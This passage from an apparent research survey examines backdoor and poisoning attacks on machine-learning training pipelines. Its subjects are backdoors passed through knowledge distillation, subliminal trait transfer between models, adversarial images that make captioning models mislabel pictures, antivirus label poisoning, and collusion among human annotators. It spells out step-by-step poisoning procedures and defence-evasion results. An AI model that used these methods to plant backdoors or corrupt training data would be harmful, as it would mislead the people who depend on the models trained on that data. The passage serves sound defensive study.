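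Wang and Zhao argue that this happened in both ADBA and SCAR. To test this, they distil a second student from a clean teacher, apply the same trigger to its test pictures, and compare the trigger's success rates on the two students. Only the difference can come from a planted backdoor. The table shows the range across three student designs that matched the teacher's outputs.

| Attack and images | Attack success, clean teacher's students | Attack success, altered teacher's students | Clean accuracy, clean teacher's students | Clean accuracy, altered teacher's students |
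|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 95.3–96.4% | 91.6–95.6% | 90.3–91.2% | 80.3–80.7% |
| ADBA, 50 ImageNet classes | 0.8–1.1% | 53.8–62.0% | 75.2–76.6% | 51.7–54.4% |
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 3.4–3.7% | 93.1–99.2% | 90.3–91.2% | 89.8–90.6% |
| BackWeak, 50 ImageNet classes | 2.4–2.6% | 69.7–81.4% | 75.2–76.6% | 74.5–75.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the ADBA trigger worked slightly better on control students, which had not been trained by an altered teacher, than on students that had. Planting the backdoor therefore gained the attacker nothing, and it lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points. BackWeak passes this control easily on both datasets.

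On ImageNet the ADBA trigger is harmless to clean models, so the student's response to it must have come from the altered teacher. But this was hardly a usable backdoor, because the teacher's accuracy on clean images had dropped to 27.34%. Attack success in the MobileNet-V2 student was 62.02%, but adding the trigger raised the share of images assigned to the target class by only about 18 percentage points, so the student must already have been assigning more than 40% of images without the trigger to that class.

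These figures come from Wang and Zhao's own version of ADBA, because the original code is not public. They also weakened the ADBA trigger on CIFAR-10, and its success rate in the student fell from 91.62% to 6.71%. They take this as proof that the attack depends on fooling clean models. This evidence is less convincing than the control, because at the weakest setting the trigger worked on only 8.09% of pictures even in the altered teacher, so weakening the trigger may simply have disabled it.

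SCAR's own method supports the criticism. Before training the altered teacher, the attacker designs the trigger to fool a clean teacher and a clean student. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the trigger resembles a universal adversarial perturbation, and that any accurate model trained on similar data is likely to be vulnerable. Their results list an attack success rate of exactly 0 for every clean model, but these zeros probably weren't measured with SCAR's trigger, because it is designed to fool clean models. When they replaced the trigger with a white patch, the success rate in the students dropped to about 1% or 2%.

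Wang and Zhao ran only a simplified version of the SCAR attack, with no stand-in student. In this version, the attacker designs the trigger and then trains a teacher to ignore it. The table shows the results for different limits on how much the trigger could change a pixel. The middle column is the increase in the share of pictures that a clean teacher assigned to the target class.

| Largest pixel change (of 255) | Increase on a clean teacher | Attack success, altered teacher's student |
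|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.4 points | 4.5% |
| 16 | 69.7 points | 32.5% |
| 24 | 88.0 points | 61.2% |
| 32 | 89.8 points | 87.1% |

In the second and third rows, the clean teacher was much easier to fool than the altered teacher's student. The comparison is rough because the two networks have different designs, but the altered teacher seems to have passed on some of its resistance to the trigger, and so may have protected the student. When Wang and Zhao used BackWeak's weak trigger in this set-up, it fooled the student about 2% of the time.

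The stand-in does make a difference in the full attack. Chen and colleagues measured 99.94% in the MobileNet-V2 student and 86.31% in the EfficientViT with it, and 82.92% and 31.42% without it. The stand-in may help to plant a backdoor, or it may only stop the teacher's resistance from reaching the student. Testing SCAR's trigger on students of a clean teacher would settle the question, but neither team reports that test.

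Whether the weakness came from the teacher or from ordinary training, an attacker who has the SCAR trigger can fool the finished student almost every time on CIFAR-10. The warning about testing the teacher also holds, because a SCAR teacher resists a trigger that works on its students. But if Wang and Zhao are right, replacing the teacher with a trustworthy one would not protect the student, and the owner would need defences against adversarial patterns instead. This would also explain why SCAR survived attempts to repair the teacher, since repair can't remove a weakness that clean models share.

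### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from outputs that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in 2025, mainly in language models. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated one such experiment, fine-tuning a student on number sequences written by a language model that preferred cats. This student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

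Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, reran this experiment 100 times. Their network takes an MNIST digit and produces 13 numbers, one for each of the ten digits and three with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher on 50,000 labelled digits using only the ten class outputs. The three extra outputs changed too, because they share hidden layers with the class outputs.

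The student started from the same random weights as the teacher. Kitkana and Arora trained it to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise, so it never saw a digit, a label or the teacher's class outputs. It still classified an average of 55.28% of real test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26.31% to 76.04%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives the original result as over 50%.

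The result depends heavily on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. In a similar MNIST test by Li and colleagues, a student with the teacher's starting weights reached 75.16%, compared with 9.52% for one with different starting weights.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about why this happens, which covers a teacher and a student that start from the same weights and each take one small training step. Write Δ for the change in the teacher's weights. Write J for the table of slopes that says how much each matched output changes when each weight changes. After the teacher's step, its matched outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one step to reduce half the squared difference, with step size r, then

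student's change = r × Jᵀ(JΔ)

and the overlap between the two changes is

Δ · (student's change) = r × ‖JΔ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. That direction reduced the teacher's training loss, so a small enough step by the student will also reduce this loss or, to a first approximation, leave it unchanged. The result holds for any images and any choice of matched outputs.

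For example, suppose the network has two weights, the teacher's step was (3, 1), and the matched output is the first weight minus the second, so J is (1, −1). The outputs then differ by 2, and the student moves by r × (2, −2). Its second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the overlap is r × (6 − 2) = 4r, so overall the student still moves towards the teacher.

The theorem covers much less than the experiments. The overlap can be zero, in which case the student learns nothing about the trait. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, the difference in their outputs mostly reflects the two random starting points, and the overlap can have either sign. The proof also covers only one training step, while real training takes thousands.

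Kitkana and Arora found that, over a whole training run, the student's update pointed at least slightly towards better digit recognition at 78% of the steps. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When they removed the component of each update that pointed towards better digit recognition, digit accuracy fell to 10.14%, although the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. Many very small changes in the same direction therefore explain the effect in this network. Li and colleagues extend the mathematics to many steps, but they assume that the other influences on the student average out to zero, so the extension is not a guarantee.

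### Does the trigger have to occur in the distillation images?

Lee and colleagues write that a backdoor passes to the student only when its trigger naturally occurs in the distillation images, because the student learns only from those images. This claim describes ordinary backdoors well, and DAR relies on it, but it is too strong as a general rule.

The best evidence against it is BackWeak's test of fine-tuning rates. The attack's success rate in the student ranged from 3.64% to 97.43% depending on the fine-tuning rate, while the kind of trigger and the distillation images stayed the same, so the contents of the images can't explain the difference. BackWeak even worked with a plain white 5×5-pixel patch, much like the original BadNets triggers. The patch had almost no effect on a clean teacher, but the attack succeeded in the student 75.26% to 91.42% of the time, depending on the kind of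 distillation.

The MNIST experiment is a similar but extreme case, since random noise contains no digits. It involves an ordinary skill instead of a backdoor, but the theorem applies to any trait the teacher learned by training, which could include a response to a trigger. Whether a backdoor passes to the student depends on whether the teacher's outputs on the distillation images carry some trace of it. That trace can come from a trigger that occurs in those images or from fine-tuning like BackWeak's.

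The theorem does not explain BackWeak, whose students have different architectures from their teachers and so can't share their starting weights. The theorem is more relevant when a team starts the student from the same public checkpoint as the teacher. Pang and colleagues removed backdoors by distilling a suspicious model into a copy of itself, after replacing some of the copy's weights with random ones. The random weights may have helped by weakening the connection between teacher and student that subliminal learning needs.

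Distillation removes ordinary backdoors less reliably from pretrained encoders (networks that turn images into features for classifiers to use) than from classifiers. In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) distilled backdoored encoders on clean data. This reduced attack success from 80.87% to 27.51%, but also lowered accuracy by 6.35%.

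## Honest labelling systems that return wrong labels

A team with a trustworthy teacher and a secure label file can still get wrong labels if an attacker supplies some of the images. The attacker can alter a photograph of a deer so that a sound model classifies it as a frog. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example, and the change is often too faint for a person to notice.

"Clean images" can therefore refer to image quality or image integrity. An image has quality if it looks good and shows what it should, and integrity if nobody has altered it since it left a trusted source. A reviewer can judge quality by looking, but needs a trusted original or a hash (a short fingerprint of the file) recorded earlier to judge integrity, and a picture from the web usually comes with neither. FLIP and DAR work on images that have both quality and integrity. The attacks in this section need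 altered images, so they would fail if a team could confirm the integrity of every image.

Some people alter pictures for reasons that aren't criminal. Scientific American describes artists who protect their work with Glaze and Nightshade, which change how an AI model processes an image but leave it looking much the same to people. An integrity check would reject these pictures, even though they would pass a quality check.

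Outsiders can also get altered pictures into existing collections. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, so whoever buys a domain on the list can replace the pictures there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) simulated this on a dataset of 400 million images, using domains that an attacker could buy for $1,000 in total. In 60% of attempts, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model give a chosen picture the wrong label the attacker wanted.

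### Models that label their own training images

In semi-supervised learning, a classifier trains on a few labelled images and labels the rest itself. In a method called FixMatch, the classifier predicts a class for each unlabelled image. If its confidence is high enough, it uses the predicted class as the label and trains on a heavily distorted copy of the image with that label.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Connor and Emanuele (2022) attacked FixMatch, trained on CIFAR-10 with only 250 labelled images. In one set of tests, the attacker took 500 unlabelled images of the target class, made their content harder to recognise and added a trigger to all four corners. The highest average attack success they report is 96.9%.

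Those pictures belonged to the target class, so the attacker didn't need the classifier to mislabel them. An attacker who uses pictures of other classes needs the classifier to assign them to the target class. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) tested such an attack, DeHiB, and found that it failed because the classifier didn't assign the altered pictures to that class. An attacker with a copy of the labelling model can check in advance whether it will mislabel the pictures.

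### A clean teacher and altered distillation images

Ma and colleagues use this advantage to attack knowledge distillation. The attacker can't change the clean teacher but can add images to the distillation set. An ordinary backdoor doesn't work well here because if the attacker adds pictures of deer with a white patch and labels them "frog", the teacher still classifies them as deer. On CIFAR-10, this backdoor's success rate fell from almost 100% when the student learned only from the supplied labels (α = 0) to almost zero when it learned only from the teacher (α = 1).

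The attacker therefore prepares each picture so that the teacher agrees with the wrong label:

1. Take a picture of a deer and alter its pixels until the teacher classifies it as a frog.
2. Put a white patch of three by three pixels in the bottom right corner.
3. Ask the teacher again. If it no longer answers "frog", return to the first step.
4. Add the picture to the distillation set with the label "frog".

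The student is trained on many pictures with the patch that the teacher classifies as frogs, so it learns to associate the patch with frogs. To use the backdoor, the attacker only has to add the patch to an ordinary picture of a deer. The teacher would still classify the patched picture correctly.

Ma and colleagues tried eleven ways of altering the pixels, with a ResNet-18 teacher and a student about half its size. The table shows four of them. PGD changes the image in many small steps, FGSM changes it in one, CW looks for a very small change that fools the teacher, and OnePixel changes very few pixels.

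| Alteration | Clean accuracy, α = 1 | Attack success, α = 0.5 | Attack success, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean distillation set) | 77% | 4% | 3% |
| PGD | 81% | 99% | 99% |
| OnePixel | 61% | 82% | 56% |
| FGSM | 82% | 68% | 24% |
| CW | 82% | 13% | 6% |

The last column is the best test of whether an honest teacher can pass on a backdoor, because at α = 1 the student is not trained on the attacker's own labels. Six of the eleven methods still had an attack success rate above 90%.

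CW also fools the teacher, but it hardly plants a backdoor. Ma and colleagues suggest that the student may learn to recognise the alteration instead of the patch, and the alteration is missing when the attacker uses the backdoor. The teacher's outputs may also be less stable on these pictures. An attacker therefore needs both wrong labels and a trigger that is the easiest thing for the student to learn from the mislabelled pictures.

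In the main tests, the attacker replaced all 5,000 deer images in the training set. Ma and colleagues also tried replacing fewer. Attack success was about 75% when they replaced 10% of the deer images, or 1% of the whole dataset, and rose above 95% when they replaced all of them. Clean accuracy stayed close to 75% throughout.

These accuracy figures are weak evidence of how easily an owner would notice the attack. The student with no altered images reached only 77%, while ResNets in other CIFAR-10 experiments usually exceed 90%. The PGD students also scored higher than this control. A test with properly trained students would give a better estimate of how much accuracy the attack removes.

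For a second test, Ma and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes, with Chihuahua as the source and Egyptian cat as the target. They made the altered pictures with BigGAN, an image generator that can gradually turn one class into another. They kept pictures they judged to look like Chihuahuas but that the teacher classified as Egyptian cats by a margin of at least 10 percentage points. The patch was 24 pixels wide on pictures 224 pixels wide.

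With a ResNet teacher and student at α = 0.5, the attack succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 7% for a student distilled on clean pictures. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 81% for the clean student. At α = 1, the attack succeeded 90% of the time, but accuracy fell from 77% to 51%. The attack also succeeded at least 92% of the time in small vision transformers, but these students classified 19% to 39% of Chihuahuas with the patch as Egyptian cats even without the attack.

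The ImageNet test is weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 test. Ma and colleagues don't report testing whether other people would see a Chihuahua in the generated pictures. If a picture has come to look like a cat, the teacher's label is correct. The attacker also supplied all the distillation pictures for both classes, which is much more control than someone who contributes a few pictures to a large collection would have. The patch was on every Egyptian cat and no Chihuahua, so it was unusually easy to learn.

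To prepare the pictures, the attacker also needs the teacher or a close copy, which is easy to get if the teacher is a public download. Ma and colleagues suggest that owners reject images whose teacher label changes after a slight transformation and look for groups of similar images that the teacher assigns to an unrelated class. They didn't test either defence. A reviewer might also notice the same white square on hundreds of pictures.

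### Captioning models that write the wrong caption

Companies that train image generators also rely on automatic labelling. A generator learns from captioned pictures, and a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, often writes the captions. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 well-known generators and found training-data information for ten. Nine of the ten used pictures from the internet. Every documented generator since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 used automatic captions, and all but OpenAI's and Google's used a captioning model that anyone can download.

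An attacker can exploit this by posting altered pictures online. Suppose the attacker wants a generator to draw statues when someone asks for a cat. The attacker takes a photograph of a statue, s, and one of a cat, c, and looks for a small change δ that will

minimise: distance between φ(s + δ) and φ(c)

with no pixel changed by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255

Here φ is the part of the captioning model that turns a picture into numbers. If the two sets of numbers are close enough, the model describes the statue as a cat. The company then trains its generator on a picture of a statue with a caption about a cat. If the attacker had simply posted the statue with a false caption, the captioning model would have replaced the caption with a correct one.

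Wu and colleagues tested three public captioning models. They counted the attack as successful only if the caption named the false subject, left out the true one and matched a picture of the false subject better than a picture of the true one. It succeeded 71% to 73% of the time on one image collection and 89% to 93% on another. Changing the instructions to the captioning model made little difference.

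They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator, on 12,500 captioned pictures, trying to corrupt 25 subjects at once. The next table shows how often the generator's pictures no longer showed the requested subject, according to an automatic classifier.

| Mislabelled pictures per subject | Requested subject missing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 125 | 95% |

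With 125 pictures for each of 25 subjects, a quarter of the fine-tuning set had wrong captions. But the attack also worked when Wu and colleagues trained an older generator from scratch on about 500,000 pictures, 2.5% of which had wrong captions. The requested subject was missing from 97% of the pictures it generated. These tests used only altered pictures that had already fooled the captioning model, so a real attacker would have to post more of them.

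This attack has no hidden trigger, so anyone who asks the generator for a cat can see that something is wrong. An automatic labeller that mistakes a statue for a cat would give a classifier the same kind of wrong label, though Wu and colleagues didn't train classifiers.

### Defences against altered pictures

Filtering by image quality hardly helped. Wu and colleagues set each filter to discard 5% of the good pictures. At that setting, a filter based on an automatic quality score removed only 6% of the altered pictures, little better than discarding pictures at random. A filter for badly written captions removed 1%, because the false captions were fluent and detailed.

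Checking whether each picture matches its caption worked much better at first. Wu and colleagues measured the match with CLIP, and their filter removed every altered picture. When they gave the attacker full knowledge of the defences, the attacker changed each picture to fool CLIP as well, and the filter removed only 6% of them.

Simple changes to a picture before captioning had the same problem. The table shows how often the captioning model still produced the attacker's caption in tests on the four pairs of subjects for which the attack worked best.

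| Change before captioning | Basic attack | Attack adapted to the defences |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% |
| Random noise | 26% | 63% |

A stronger method, DiffPure, uses an image generator to redraw each picture without the attacker's changes. It reduced the adapted attack's success rate to 1.7%, but took more than 26 days to process 50,000 pictures on one graphics processor. It also damaged the pictures so much that a standard caption filter would discard over a quarter of a company's training set.

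Using several captioning models gave limited protection. Wu and colleagues had three models caption each picture and used CLIP to choose among the captions. When they always chose the caption with the highest CLIP score, the attacker's caption won 99% of the time, because the adapted pictures also fool CLIP. Choosing more randomly reduced this to 38%, but the requested subject was still missing from 60% of the generator's pictures. The researchers didn't test a rule that discards a picture when the models disagree.

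Keeping the captioning model secret also gives only partial protection. Wu and colleagues altered pictures to fool eight public image encoders, then submitted them to commercial captioning services. Microsoft's service wrote the wrong caption for 42% of them and Google's for 45%. When they fine-tuned an image generator on pictures that had fooled Microsoft's service, the requested subject was missing from its output 82% of the time. With pictures that had fooled Google's service, it was missing 73% of the time. Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact. Wu and colleagues plan to release a version of the attack for artists who want to deter companies from training on their pictures.

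Newer models have the same weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used slightly altered pictures to fool six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% in tests of disguising a person's identity or hiding sexual content. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) made captioning models write a chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time by changing 7 of the 577 patches into which the models divide a picture. The same change works on any picture.

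*PDA* (2026) proposes repairing a caption by splitting it into separate claims, such as the main subject and the number of objects, and asking a vision-language model about each. Answers that conflict with the caption can be used to correct it. But the model answers from the same altered picture, so an attack that makes the whole picture resemble a cat might make these answers wrong too.

### Antivirus labels

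Developers of malware detectors already train on labels from VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file for dozens of antivirus engines to scan. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) hid small, known malicious files inside 160 harmless Android apps, and VirusTotal flagged all 160. In a separate simulation, they added five slightly different copies of TikTok's data, labelled as malware, to a training set of about 33,000 apps. These copies made up 0.015% of the set. Detectors then flagged the real TikTok in 80% to 100% of runs when set to allow 1% false alarms, and in 0% to 90% when set to allow 0.1%. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 13 antivirus engines and changed Windows files' labels from harmless to malicious and the reverse. With wrong labels making up 0.06% of the training set for each target, detectors misclassified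 92.08% of 60 chosen programs. On VirusTotal, harmless files went from 0 to 25.9 detections on average, but altered malware still had 29.4, too many to pass as harmless. Image datasets have the same basic weakness if outsiders can submit files and an automatic service labels them. The percentages don't apply to images, because antivirus engines often look for exact byte patterns that barely affect the detectors. An image labeller and the classifier that learns from it both use the pixels, so a change that fools the labeller can also affect what the classifier learns. These malware attacks also target particular programs, so they don't show how few wrong labels would plant a trigger that works on many images.

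## Human annotation at scale: the Scale AI reports

Companies that don't trust an automatic labeller can pay people to label their data, usually through an annotation company that recruits the workers and returns the labels. Scale AI, one of the best known, finds freelancers through its own platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion in June 2025. That month, Business Insider and Inc. magazine both reported on Scale AI's internal documents.

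### Open files and spam

Business Insider found that Scale AI ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs. Anyone with the link could open the files and edit some of them. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarises what the reporters found in 85 documents. These included at least seven confidential manuals for work on Google's chatbot Bard, labelled audio clips for Meta and 700 prompts for xAI. Other files listed thousands of contractors by their private email addresses, with notes such as "high quality" or "cheating". Scale AI replied that it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly.

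The Inc. report was about "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme in which specialists were supposed to train Google's models. Landymore writes in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that contractors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and chatbot output between March 2023 and April 2024. A former manager told Inc. that nobody checked the workers' backgrounds and that Scale AI once put 800 spammers on the manager's team. Some workers who lost their accounts came back through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached a customer.

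Much of this work involved text for chatbots, and neither outlet reported a label-only backdoor. The spam also differed from an attack, because random wrong answers make a model worse but, in the FLIP experiments, didn't make it respond to a trigger.

The editable files are more relevant to image labelling, because honest annotators follow their instructions. If someone changed an image-labelling manual to say that trucks photographed under cloudy skies belong in the class "bus", the annotators would carry out a label-only attack without knowing it. Asking several of them about each picture wouldn't help, since they would all apply the same rule. This could work for a trigger that people can describe, such as the clouds in Rong and colleagues' example. It couldn't produce FLIP's labels, which follow no rule that anyone could write in a manual. Nobody has reported that an outsider changed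 Scale AI's instructions, only that outsiders could have changed some of its files.

### Later incidents and the market in accounts

Other annotation companies have had similar lapses. In July 2025, Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet listing the websites that Surge AI workers were to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's models. In *Here’s the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic’s AI*, Price (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it hadn't known about the file and that Surge AI had created it.

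Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a more serious breach in April 2026. Hackers had put malicious code into LiteLLM, a software library that Mercor and thousands of other companies used. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that an extortion group then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. The reports describe stolen data but don't mention altered labels. However, an intruder with write access to a label database could change the labels without going through the annotators.

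*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports the closest thing to deliberate mislabelling. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted to sometimes picking the worst chatbot answer to sabotage the training. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

A customer may not know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people buy, sell and rent verified accounts on Outlier and its competitors. Buyers in low-wage countries use them to earn European or American rates, and hide their location by routing their traffic through a home internet connection in the right country. One dealer claimed to prepare ten false accounts for work every day. Another man, who said he ran a team of workers in Kenya, complained that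 Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. These figures may be inflated, because the dealers also cheat buyers. A reporter paid one of them $100 and received no account. Outlier said that it verifies every contributor's identity and deactivates suspicious accounts.

There seems to be no public record of an annotator deliberately mislabelling images to plant a backdoor. That is only mildly reassuring, because a customer whose classifier lost a percentage point of accuracy would have little reason to suspect the labels.

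### How many labels are wrong without an attack

Ordinary labeling mistakes make an attacker's deliberate ones harder to spot. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) made the best-known early estimate of how common ordinary mistakes are. They found that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten test sets of images, text and audio. They used confident learning, the method behind CleanLab, to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged item to five Mechanical Turk workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

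On ImageNet, this procedure flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images, and the workers rejected the labels of 2,916 of them. Most workers agreed on the suggested replacement for only 1,428 of those. Another 597 showed both the labelled object and the suggested one. The estimates are lower bounds because nobody checked the unflagged images.

Teams that relabelled every image found many more errors. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes ReImageNet, for which seven trained annotators relabelled ImageNet's validation images by drawing boxes around the objects a person notices straight away. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from several classes. Some of the mistakes would fool almost anyone. One image labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, a nearly identical American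 snake, which the team confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) puts the ImageNet figure at 11.1%, using the same annotations without the uncertain ones. ReaL, a relabelling from 2020, gives 15.7%. For CIFAR-10's test set, Guo counts a label as wrong if the most common answer from about 50 people was a different class.

| Image dataset | Wrong labels, 2021 estimate | Wrong labels, every image relabelled |
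|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.15% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54% | 0.8% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 1.54% | – |
| ImageNet | 5.83% | 11.1% or 15.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.85% | – |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 10.12% | – |

Most of these figures are for test or validation images, and the error rate among training labels may differ. If it is about the same, ImageNet's 1.2 million training labels include over 130,000 mistakes. An attacker who changed 2% of the labels would add about 24,000 more.

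If a team has experts recheck 1,000 random labels, they should find about 111 mistakes at the ordinary error rate of 11.1%, and about 129 with the attack. Chance typically moves such a count by about 10. How the experts define a mistake matters even more, because by ReaL's standard the same 1,000 labels would contain about 157 mistakes without an attack. So the team couldn't tell from the count whether anyone had tampered with the labels.

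The same check would work on CIFAR-10 against FLIP's 1,000 flipped labels, which are 2% of the dataset. The experts should find about 8 mistakes without the attack and 28 with it, and chance typically moves the count by only 3. The best-known demonstration of a label-only backdoor therefore used a dataset where a recheck would probably have exposed it. Smaller attacks are harder to detect, even on CIFAR-10. The 300 flips that were enough with corner patches would raise the expected count from 8 to 14, and GCB's 45 wrong labels would raise it only to 9.

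Checking which classes were confused also helps. Ordinary errors mostly involve similar classes. For example, Northcutt and colleagues note that people are more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player. A few hundred trucks labelled "deer" would therefore stand out in a list of errors sorted by class. Dogs labelled "cat" would stand out much less, and Dey and Islam's backdoor worked for that pair too.

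In object detection, annotators draw a box around each object and name it. The easiest attack to hide would be leaving objects out, as Chen and colleagues did with traffic lights in their multi-label attack, because missing boxes are already a common mistake. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports 1,835 missing boxes in the training images of Pascal VOC but only 29 wrong class names, so a few hundred renamed objects would stand out.

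A team can also choose which labels to recheck instead of sampling them at random. In one of Guo's tests, 61% of the ImageNet validation images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabeled. Statistical label audits extend this idea.

### Majority votes and collusion

The usual protection against careless annotators is to have several people label each image and keep the most common answer. If three annotators each mislabel 10% of images, and their mistakes are independent, at least two will be wrong on only 2.8% of images. With five annotators, at least three will be wrong on about 0.9%.

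The same arithmetic applies to collusion. Let p be the share of annotators who work for the attacker, and suppose the company assigns images at random from a large pool of workers. The colluders then hold a majority on

three votes: 3p²(1 − p) + p³

five votes: 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.1, these are 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028 and about 0.0086. The table applies the formulas to an attacker who has chosen 1,000 images in advance, as FLIP requires, and wants to change their labels.

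| Share of annotators colluding | Labels changed, one vote per image | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 7 | 1 |
| 10% | 100 | 28 | 9 |
| 20% | 200 | 104 | 58 |
| 30% | 300 | 216 | 163 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 100% (the vendor itself) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An attacker who controls a tenth of the annotators changes 28 labels when each image gets three votes. That is far too few for FLIP, which mostly failed even with 150. GCB is more worrying because 45 wrong labels were enough on CIFAR-10, but those labels were on the 45 images in which its feature was strongest. Colluding annotators would be able to mislabel only a scattered few of those images, and the rest would keep correct labels that work against the backdoor.

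The colluders could also wait to see which images they control. On CIFAR-10, a tenth of the annotators would hold a majority on about 1,400 of the 50,000 training images, more than the 1,000 labels that FLIP changes. But only about 140 of those images would show trucks, and FLIP's truck attack made most of its flips on truck images.

All of this depends on random assignment. If annotators can pick their own tasks, two colluders can claim each of the 1,000 chosen images and change every label. That takes 2,000 votes out of 150,000, or 1.3% of the work.

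It also depends on counting people correctly. On a project with 400 accounts, one person with 40 of them controls a tenth of the accounts. That person needs no accomplices and can see which images the 40 accounts have in common.

Honest annotators can also make the same mistake. Volkov and colleagues say that majority voting reduces random errors but leaves systematic ones, and cite a finding that one expert's label beats the average of ten crowd labels on fine distinctions. Three people who don't know the difference between the two snakes can all choose the wrong one. Chatbots can also cause shared errors. Cox found that companies had fired several contractors for using AI in their work, and one contractor said it happened all the time. If three annotators paste a picture into the same model and copy its answer, the customer pays for three labels but gets only one independent judgment, and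 a picture altered to fool the model gets the same wrong label from all three.

### Weighing annotators and testing them

A majority vote counts everyone equally. A model of annotator reliability gives more weight to people who are usually right. The classic version, which the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates a table for each annotator of how often they give each answer when the true class is, say, truck. It then combines the votes on an image:

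probability that the true class is k ∝ (share of images in class k) × (product, over the annotators, of the probability that each would give their answer if the class were k)

Suppose trucks and deer are equally common, Ann is right 95% of the time, and Bob and Cal are each right 60% of the time. Ann says "truck" and the other two say "deer". The product for truck is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152, and for deer it is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability of truck is therefore 0.152 ÷ 0.170, or 89%, so Ann's label is chosen over the majority's.

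The annotators' tables are unknown at the start, so the method begins with the majority labels. It uses the labels to estimate the tables, uses the tables to improve the labels, and repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

An attacker can exploit this by labeling almost every image correctly. An annotator who mislabels only the 1,000 chosen images is right on 98% of CIFAR-10 and may get more weight than an honest but careless one. The attack can still show up in the table, which has a separate row for each class. If the 1,000 images are all trucks labeled as deer, the truck row will show that this annotator calls a fifth of all trucks deer, as long as most of the other votes are honest. If the vendor controls every vote, the annotators all agree and all get high reliability estimates.

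Hidden test questions with known answers, like the control images in *Places*, don't depend on the other annotators. They are very good at catching the kind of spam Inc. described, since someone who picks among ten classes at random will get about 2 of 20 right. They are much worse at catching a small number of deliberate errors. The chance that an annotator who mislabels 3% of images at random answers all 20 correctly is

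0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

With 100 questions, the chance of passing falls to about 5%. But an honest annotator who mislabels 3% of images has the same chance, so a buyer who requires a perfect score will mostly reject honest workers.

An attacker who mislabels only a fixed list of images is even more likely to pass. If the 20 questions are random images from CIFAR-10 and the attacker's list has 1,000 images, the chance of passing is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If the questions come from outside the dataset, the attacker answers them all honestly and always passes. The buyer's best option is to draw the questions from the dataset and ask enough of them about each class. When a fifth of the trucks are on the attacker's list, 20 questions about trucks leave only about a 1% chance of a perfect score. Asking 20 questions per class is feasible for CIFAR-10, where each annotator would answer 200, but not for ImageNet,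 whose 1,000 classes would require 20,000.

### Buying labels

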